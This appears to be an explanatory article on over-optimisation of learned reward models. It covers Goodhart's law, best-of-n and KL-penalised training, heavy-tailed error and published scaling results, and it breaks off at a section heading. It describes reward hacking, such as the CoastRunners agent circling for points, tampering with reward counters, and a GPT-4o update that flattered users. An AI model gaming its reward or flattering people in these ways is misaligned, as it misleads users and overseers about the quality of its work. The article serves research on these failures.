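# Over-optimisation of learned proxy objectives and conflict between the modules of an AI system

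## What a proxy objective, a module and a sub-objective are

Designers who train an AI system by trial and error need a score for comparing its attempts. Over-optimisation occurs when that score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls. A related problem occurs when designers split a goal into several scores, or a system into several parts with separate targets. Improving one score or part can then do more harm elsewhere than good. Both problems arise because what people want from a system differs from what they can compute about it.

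*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, gives a simple example of the gap. It describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The OpenAI team trained the agent to collect points, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

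The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. In CoastRunners, it was finishing the race. The points were the proxy, a measurable score that training optimises in place of the true objective. The agent is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions or, in a language model, to answers. Circling in the lagoon was reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the proxy by exploiting its flaws rather than by serving the true objective. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) say that a proxy misspecifies the goal whenever it fails to rank outcomes as the true objective would. The CoastRunners score failed in this way because it ranked a burning boat in a lagoon above a boat that finished.

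In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart described the general form of the problem while writing about monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. Most people now quote a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and call it Goodhart's law. This wording does not specify how soon the collapse comes, or whether some measures remain reliable as targets.

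### Fitting a score to people's choices

A racing game has a built-in score, but helpfulness and tact don't, so engineers who want helpful answers from a language model fit a score to examples of judgements made by people or by another AI model. This fitted score is called a reward model. Lambert describes the standard method step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A person reads a prompt and two answers to it, then picks the better answer. Engineers collect many such choices, take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole model until its numbers fit the choices as well as they can.

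The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The training loss on this pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The gradient with respect to the two scores is nearly three times as large if they chose B.

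Scores of 102 and 101 would have produced the same 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a reward model's score has no natural zero, and a score of 5 is meaningful only in comparison with another score from the same reward model. This makes it awkward to add the scores of two reward models together.

The true objective cannot be measured directly, but experimenters can use a large, fixed reward model to stand in for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) label pairs of answers with such a "gold" reward model and train smaller proxy models on the labels. They can then track both the gold score and the proxy score.

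### Training a policy on the score

Engineers then use the reward model to train the policy, which starts as a language model that can already follow instructions. This starting version is the reference policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

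KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy. Each answer has a log-ratio, which is the natural logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is the average of these log-ratios over the answers that the new policy gives, measured in nats. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, each with probability one half under the reference policy. If training moves the split to 90–10, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the new policy always gives the same answer, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

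Larger divergences can also be interpreted. If a system samples from the reference policy until an answer falls in a chosen set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* points out. Restricting a policy to what used to be the best 1% of its answers therefore gives a divergence of 4.6 nats.

Most training methods penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point. In the standard objective, as Wang and colleagues write it, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a coefficient the designers choose. The penalty is crude because, as Gao and colleagues note, some changes to a policy increase the divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

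Best-of-n is a cruder way to optimise against a reward model, and it leaves the policy's parameters alone. The system draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The resulting KL divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the formula above by placing every possible answer on a scale from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest) according to its rank under the reference policy. A random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws has density n × v^(n−1) at point v, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The average logarithm of that density is the formula. Four draws give 0.64 nats, 64 give 3.17, and about 60,000 give 10.

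The formula assumes that answers never tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that when they can, the formula gives only an upper bound. For the prompt with two possible answers, the most the system can do after 60,000 draws is return the higher-scoring answer every time, so the true divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives about 10.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does change the parameters. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a replacement for proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in DeepSeekMath's own training run, and the reward model scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four answers with scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 have an average of 4 and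 a standard deviation of 1.41, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, while a clipping rule and a KL penalty limit each update.

Because of the division, scores of 3.99, 4, 4 and 4.01 produce the same four advantages, so a difference that may be only noise in the reward model affects the policy as strongly as a large one. If all the answers scored the same, the formula would divide by zero, so the version in *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator.

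### Two ways to divide a goal

So far we have considered one policy with one score. Designers usually want several things at once, and one way to train for them is to give the same policy several scores. Each score is called a component reward, and the formula that combines them into a single training signal is called the aggregation rule.

The rule for combining component rewards can change which answer ranks first. Suppose designers score answers for accuracy and for tone, each from 0 to 1. Answer A gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for tone; answer B gets 0.6 and 0.9. A plain average puts B first, 0.75 to 0.55. If accuracy counts four times as much as tone, A is first, 0.76 to 0.66. If the lower of the two scores decides, B is first again, 0.6 to 0.2. The same component rewards would therefore train the policy towards A under the second rule and towards B under the other two.

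InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human preferences, used a weighted aggregation rule. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a combined objective made up of the reward model's score, a KL penalty and a term that continued the model's original training on ordinary text, with separate coefficients for the penalty and the text term. Such weights can go wrong in deployed products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o whose training included a reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, that reward overpowered the primary rewards, and the updated model validated nearly anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later.

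The other way is to divide the system. A module is a part of a system that has been trained, prompted or designed for its own target, which is called its sub-objective. PPO, for example, trains two networks side by side, a policy and a value model. The policy's sub-objective is a high reward. The value model's sub-objective is to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will go on to earn, and PPO uses this prediction as the baseline for judging the answer. A value model can predict well while the policy writes poor answers. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline instead, so it has no value model.

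A hypothetical research assistant should give short, accurate answers with good sources. If it has several scores and one policy, a single model writes the whole answer, and the rewards for accuracy, sourcing and brevity are combined into one number. If it has several modules, a search module might be scored on the relevance of the pages it retrieves, a writing module on readability, and a checking module on the number of errors it flags. All three modules can score well while the user gets a bad answer. For example, the search module might return forty relevant pages, the writing module might turn them into smooth prose but leave out the qualifications, and the checking module might flag dozens of misplaced commas.

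When a single policy has several scores that conflict, an aggregation rule sets the trade-off between them, and a designer can alter it by changing a weight. A system of modules may have no formula that trades, say, relevance against readability. The trade-off then depends on how one module's output becomes another's input, so the designer has to change those connections or the sub-objectives themselves. Some systems combine the two designs, with several component rewards inside each module.

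### Telling over-optimisation apart from other faults

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes over-optimisation as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. The term therefore applies to a phase of optimisation, and recognising that phase requires both the proxy score and some measure of the true objective.

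A reward model can also be inaccurate from the start. Engineers can check for this before any optimisation by counting how often the reward model's scores agree with people's choices on pairs outside its training data. Gao and colleagues fitted two very small reward models that did barely better than chance, and left them out of their analysis. Optimising against a reward model whose scores are effectively random gives no reliable improvement at any stage. Over-optimisation also requires errors in the reward model, but it can happen even when the reward model passed its checks. Such a reward model agrees with people on the reference policy's answers and improves the policy for a while, then fails once optimisation has led the policy to kinds of answer that the checks never covered.

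Overfitting looks similar on a chart, with one line rising and another falling, but both lines measure the same task on different data. The system does well on examples it trained on and badly on new ones. In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy does get better at the proxy, but the proxy is the wrong measure. One way to tell them apart is to give the policy fresh prompts and score its answers with the reward model. If the score falls below its level on the training prompts, the policy has overfitted. If the score holds up and people still like the answers less, the policy has over-optimised. The two can occur together, because a reward model may overfit its own training comparisons and so acquire errors that the policy later exploits.

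Tampering with the reward channel means interfering with the machinery that produces the score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The boat did neither, because it earned its points under the rules of the game. A tampering agent would have rewritten the points counter or fed it false readings. Wang and colleagues list over-optimisation and tampering among the synonyms and near-synonyms of reward hacking. This usage is common, but it hides the fact that the two need different remedies. Securing the counter stops tampering but would not have changed what the boat did in the lagoon. The distinction is less clear when the reward depends on people. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) counts influencing the users who train a reward model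 as tampering, and an answer that flatters its rater does this to a small degree without changing any code.

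## Why choosing by an imperfect score fails under strong selection

A system can over-optimise a reward model just by choosing whatever scores highest, without tampering with anything. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with the true objective.

Regressional failure comes from noise in the score. The highest-scoring answer tends to be one whose error happened to raise its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, which is an imperfect guide to ability. Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches a range where the score's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so a formula that estimates storm damage from its readings fails in the worst storms.

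Causal failure occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. Adversarial failure involves another agent with its own aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

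### The winner's curse

Noise affects every imperfect score, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the true values of answers follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The score is the sum of the two, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. Best-of-1,000 therefore returns an answer that scores 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58, on average.

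Value and error contribute equally to the score, so on average the winner's total is half value and half error, about 2.29 each. Economists call this gap between the winner's score and its value the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated the prize.

The winner is still much better than a random answer, which is worth 0 on average. Under the same assumptions, the winner is worth 1.09 on average for best-of-10, 1.77 for best-of-100 and 2.72 for best-of-10,000. Noise makes selection less efficient, since a judge who could see true values would get 3.24 from 1,000 answers. But the winner's average true value never falls as n grows, so this regressional failure is not over-optimisation. A designer who knows the two variances can correct the forecast by halving every score, although this does not change which answer wins.

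### One flawed answer in a thousand

A small change to the example makes the true value fall. Suppose the true values of ordinary answers follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores these answers without error. One answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, so it scores higher than any ordinary answer, but its true value is −1.

If none of the n draws is an exploit, the system returns the best ordinary answer. Otherwise it returns an exploit. The chance of drawing no exploit is 0.999^n, so

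expected true value = 0.999^n × m(n) − (1 − 0.999^n)

where m(n) is the average of the highest of n standard normal draws.

| n | Chance of at least one exploit | m(n) | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.24 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 3.85 | −1.00 |

The expected value peaks at about 100 draws. After that, extra draws barely improve the best ordinary answer, while the risk of drawing an exploit keeps growing. The average score rises throughout. An engineer who tested only best-of-10 would lose 0.03 to the flaw and probably not notice.

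In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result. They plot average true value against rank, on the same 0-to-1 scale that gives the KL formula for best-of-n. The expected value of best-of-n is the average of this curve, weighted by the winner's density at each rank. The weight moves towards the top ranks as n grows, and at n = 64 about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. The expected value can therefore fall as n grows only if the curve turns down somewhere. A flaw confined to the top share δ of ranks can change the expected value by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the full range of true values, so a flaw in the top thousandth has little effect until n approaches 1,000.

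### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

Real reward models make errors of many sizes, so the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. In a heavy-tailed distribution, that chance multiplied by e^(tx) therefore grows without limit for every positive t. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a distribution whose tail shrinks like 1/x³ is heavy-tailed.

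Suppose half of all answers are good and worth 1, half are bad and worth 0, and the error is independent of quality. A score of 5 could come from a good answer with an error of 4 or a bad answer with an error of 5. The chance that the answer is good depends on how much rarer the larger error is. The table gives this chance for errors that follow a normal distribution, a Laplace distribution (whose tails fall off exponentially) and a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

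| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

If errors are normally distributed, an error of 5 is about 90 times rarer than an error of 4, and this ratio keeps growing for larger errors, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good answer. Under a Laplace distribution, the ratio stays at 2.7. Under Student's t, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is hardly any evidence about quality, and the chance of a good answer returns to the 50% that random choice would give.

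Gui and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds whenever true value has a fixed range and error is independent of it. As n grows, the true value of the best-of-n answer approaches the highest possible value under normal error, levels off under Laplace error and returns to the average for a random answer under heavy-tailed error, though this return can be slow. In their simulations of up to 512 draws, the value clearly fell every time under Student's t errors with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 draws, although the theory predicts that it will eventually fall there too.

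### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Best-of-n can only return answers that the reference policy produced. Training can make a rare answer far more common, and designers rely on the KL penalty to limit this. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the penalty protects the true objective. They write the proxy as true value plus error.

Their first theorem assumes only that the proxy scores of the reference policy's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any target average score and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. For example, if the reference policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, its average is 1.5, and one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gave such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before would average about 16.5, with a KL divergence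 of only 0.15 nats from the reference policy. If it instead gave answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average would still be about 16.5, but the divergence would drop to 0.0003 nats. Raising the average of a standard normal score by 15 takes at least 112.5 nats.

The policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, so its true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value is light-tailed, a policy whose divergence from the reference policy approaches zero cannot end up with higher true value than the reference policy. Neither result requires error to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues also show that the construction works for a language model that writes one token at a time.

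"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing. The Alignment Forum discussion *when is goodhart catastrophic* compares this with catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a second task loses all its skill at the first but does not become much worse than chance at it.

For light-tailed error, Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value of the best policy under the KL penalty grows without limit as the designers reduce the penalty's coefficient β towards zero. This result requires stronger assumptions, namely that true value is light-tailed and has no upper limit, and that error is independent of true value. The contrast between light and heavy tails does not depend on the KL penalty, because it also appears when a system accepts any answer above a score threshold and the threshold rises.

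The reassuring result applies only in the limit of large n, and true value can still dip before then. Suppose the reward model scores answers correctly, except that it adds 10 points to 1 answer in 1,000, regardless of quality. The expected true value of best-of-n is 2.27 at n = 100, about 0.9 at n = 3,000 and about 2.5 at n = 100,000, when the system can choose from around 100 answers with the bonus. Gui and colleagues prove that no such dip occurs under independent normal or Laplace error.

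The heavy-tailed result also has an important limitation, because it shows that bad policies exist without showing that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues accept this, and think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which may allow true value to rise as well. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. Once rare exploits receive enormous rewards, a policy can increase its reward by making them more extreme, and it can stay within the KL limit by letting its other answers get worse.

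Limiting the range of the reward function rules out the construction but can introduce a new error. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to distinguish the largest gains and losses from smaller ones that also reach the cap.

Best-of-n is less vulnerable to heavy-tailed rewards than training is. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for a broad family of these rewards, the best-of-n proxy score grows no faster than a power of log n. This bound does not stop the true value from returning to the average when the heavy-tailed error is independent of it.

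### Errors that depend on quality

In the 1-in-1,000 example, the errors have an upper limit and are therefore light-tailed, but the true value still falls to −1. The example doesn't meet the independence condition, because large errors occur only on bad answers. Selecting for large errors therefore also selects for bad answers.

Selecting answers by score can fail even when the score's error averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value of answers follows a standard normal distribution. For answers with a true value between −1 and 1, the reward model's error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. It scores all other answers exactly. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted answers approaches 0, which is the average for answers chosen at random. Very high scores come mostly from mediocre answers, because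 the errors in their scores vary more widely than true value does.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the same idea to questions with a right answer. They treat best-of-n as a race between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the correct answers' higher average decides the race when n is small. When n is large, the group with the greater spread wins. If wrong answers have the greater spread, their highest score catches up at roughly

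n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose correct answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while wrong answers' scores have mean 0. The formula gives about 260 draws if the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores is 1.3, and about 7 if it is 1.5. The formula is an approximation for large n and gives the point where the highest correct and highest wrong scores meet, so the best n may be somewhat different.

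When a proxy's error depends on true value, selection can also produce results worse than random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail for worse answers. Stronger selection then lowers the expected true value without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when true value is close to its minimum of zero. Selection drives true value to that minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The weight of the tail therefore does not alone determine how much harm selection does when error depends on true value. A proxy that leaves out part of the goal can create this kind of dependence.

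### Measurements of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's text. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

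Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The heavy-tailed construction gains far more reward for far less divergence, though a stronger search might find sequences closer to that case. The measurements also cover only scores. A light-tailed score suggests that the error is light-tailed, but does not show that the error is independent of quality. Gao and colleagues had already observed over-optimisation in experiments with reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent.

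Later work has mostly supported the finding about tails. Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models look light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but makes extreme rewards far more influential. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and checked it with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. When they used Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off. The experiment shows that heavy tails can cause the predicted failure in a real training run, but not that current reward models have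 such tails.

Gui and colleagues tested directly whether true value falls, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt whose correctness is known. They examined 13 reward models on five tasks, 65 combinations in all. In six combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was less accurate than the average answer, and all six involved writing Python programs. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the first extra draw; one of these, Starling-7B, lost 16.5 points. The spread of the scores in the tail was a poor guide to which combinations would fail, because it does not measure whether the high-scoring answers are correct.

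Yano and colleagues suspect that the problem is more widespread. They took 10,000 answers to each problem, across 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, and scored them with six highly ranked reward models. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the condition for an eventual fall. The two findings are compatible because a set of 32 answers cannot reveal a flaw that affects one answer in 1,000, and the greater variation among wrong answers may matter only at values of n that nobody uses.

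*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) claims that true reward inevitably rises and later falls under a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. This claim is too strong if applied to every reward model, since the true value never falls in the winner's-curse example.

### What a high correlation guarantees

Designers often defend a proxy by pointing to its high correlation with the true objective. This defence works when value and error are independent and normal, because the winner's expected value is then the correlation times the expected value from selecting on true value. In the winner's-curse example, the correlation is 0.71, and 0.71 × 3.24 gives about 2.29, as before. A higher correlation therefore gives a higher expected value at every n.

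The defence fails in the 1-in-1,000 example. If exploits score 5, which is more than almost any ordinary answer, the correlation between score and true value is 0.98, and the reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-10,000 still returns an answer worth −1 almost every time.

The correlation ρ between score and true value limits how large the average prediction error can be among selected answers. Across all answers, the straight line that best predicts true value from score has a root-mean-square error of √(1 − ρ²) standard deviations of true value. If a system keeps only a share α of the answers, the average error among those it keeps can be up to √((1 − α)/α) times as large. This multiplier is 1 for the top half of answers, about 10 for the top 1% and about 32 for the top 0.1%.

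With a correlation of 0.98, the typical error is 0.19, so the average error among the top thousandth can reach about 5.9. In the example, the line predicts a value of 4.85 for exploits that are actually worth −1. This error of 5.85 is close to the largest that the correlation allows.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the score and the true goal. At a correlation of 0.9, the threshold is about half of the candidates, and at 0.99 it is about 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule assumes that errors can have a power-law tail, so it is too cautious for a designer who knows that the errors are normal and independent.

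They also simulated a recommender system whose users' tastes shift towards whatever it shows them. The measure of user satisfaction underestimated this effect, but its correlation with actual satisfaction was 0.8. Among 100,000 candidate settings, the one with the highest measured satisfaction achieved an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best setting achieved 56,539.

High average correlation is still useful evidence. In tests by Gui and colleagues, a reward model's overall accuracy at ranking answers was almost as good as a measure based only on the top scores at predicting where limiting n would help. Reward models that fail at the top are often mediocre elsewhere too, although this isn't mathematically necessary. Guarantees for correlated proxies require further conditions on the policy or the training method.

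Measuring the correlation between score and true value only among the highest-scoring answers can make the score seem less useful than it is. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when value and error are both normally distributed, and value varies more than error, this correlation falls to zero as the score threshold rises, while average true value keeps increasing. A designer who stopped optimising when the correlation disappeared would miss further gains.

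## What over-optimisation looks like when it is measured

A calculation can show that true value may fall under strong selection, but finding where the fall begins for a given reward model requires an experiment. Most later work builds on measurements that Gao and colleagues made in 2022. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because each point on a curve of quality against optimisation would otherwise have needed many human judgements. They labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs, so the labels contained no noise. They trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by PPO. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

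### The two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and set the gold score to 0 at the start. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

fits well. For reinforcement learning, the better fit was

gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall.

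Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | n, approximately | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at 148 draws. With 22,000 draws the answers are no better than with 6, and with 24 million the gain is gone. Few people would ever draw that many answers, but that divergence, 16 nats, is not extreme for reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further than best-of-n can.

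Reinforcement learning needs its own constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the second formula peaks at 7.4 nats with a gold score of 1.36, and returns to zero at about 55 nats. Whatever the constants, the best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at 4 times the divergence at its peak, and the reinforcement-learning curve does so at about 7.4 times. The score therefore falls more gradually under reinforcement learning, and it also climbs more gradually.

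Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several shapes on their data, which makes a good fit weaker evidence for them. They therefore tested the first formula on data they collected afterwards. They had chosen it using runs of up to 1,000 draws, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold score at up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training.

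The fall in the gold score also shows that the proxy's fault was not just independent, well-behaved noise. With such noise alone, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, as in the winner's-curse example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation leads the policy to produce kinds of answer that were absent from the proxy's training data. This is an interpretation of the β term, and they did not test it separately.

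### What moves the peak

Larger reward models reached higher gold scores. The constants α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count under best-of-n sampling. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, while β shrank as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues used these trends to estimate the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size.

More data helped too, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

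A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is somewhat surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are very small by current standards.

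In these runs, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score a policy reached at a given divergence from its starting point, but it did widen the gap between the proxy and gold scores at that divergence. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings, and PPO already limits how far each update can move the policy.

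KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimisation methods. With best-of-n, it grows slowly, at about ln n, whereas under unpenalised reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak gold score.

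The second formula also gives a rough estimate of how much designers gain by collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model partway through. Suppose they split a total distance d into k equal stages and start each with a fresh reward model. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score rises by βd ln k. In the example above, splitting a run that stops at the peak into two stages would raise the gold score from 1.36 to about 2.30. Gao and colleagues offer this as a calculation and did not run the experiment. The estimate must fail for large k, since the formula breaks down over short distances.

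### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If designers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the improvement in true reward is at most of the order of

√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of the two quantities, the divergence budget or the amount of data, sets the limit, so a designer gains nothing by increasing only the larger one.

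The proof uses a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of them admissible. The designers see M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt, and then pick an admissible answer. In full, the bound on their average gain is

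σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The first half of the bound comes from the divergence budget. Under the reference policy, the choice of answer is independent of its reward. By a standard inequality, a policy within K nats of the reference can raise an average by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Minimising over t gives σ√(2K). Solving for K with σ = 1 and a gain of 15 gives the previous section's figure of 112.5 nats for raising a standard normal score by 15.

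The second half follows from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. Even if a policy had exact values for the answers it had data on, it could do no better than pick the best admissible one among them, and the highest of about 2pM normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show that designers can get within a constant factor of the bound by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives a complete ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, designers could rank 774 answers. If every answer is admissible and σ is 1, the best of the 774 is worth about 3.2 on average, compared with an upper bound of 5.16. If the labels are noisy, designers can rank answers by the share of comparisons each one wins, and the loss from mistakes disappears as the number of answers grows.

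Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the ceiling slowly. Under the same assumptions, the ceiling is 4.17 with 3,000 comparisons, and a hundredfold increase to 300,000 raises it by less than a quarter.

The practical advice is to let K grow in line with log M, because slower growth misses improvements that the data could support and faster growth risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many draws. The ranking scheme stops improving at roughly half the upper bound's budget, so the right increase could be nearer 1.2 nats. The advice doesn't give a starting value for K, which also depends on p, and nobody can determine p from a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, the useful budget is about 13 nats if p is 1 and about 6 if p is one in a thousand.

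The theorem explains why gains level off, but not why true reward can fall. Its proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons. The average true reward of a chosen answer then equals its average proxy score, so a larger budget may not raise average true reward but never lowers it. True reward falls only if the reward model makes worse use of its data than this ideal proxy, and the size of the fall depends on the model's errors, including the tails of their distribution.

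### Testing the law

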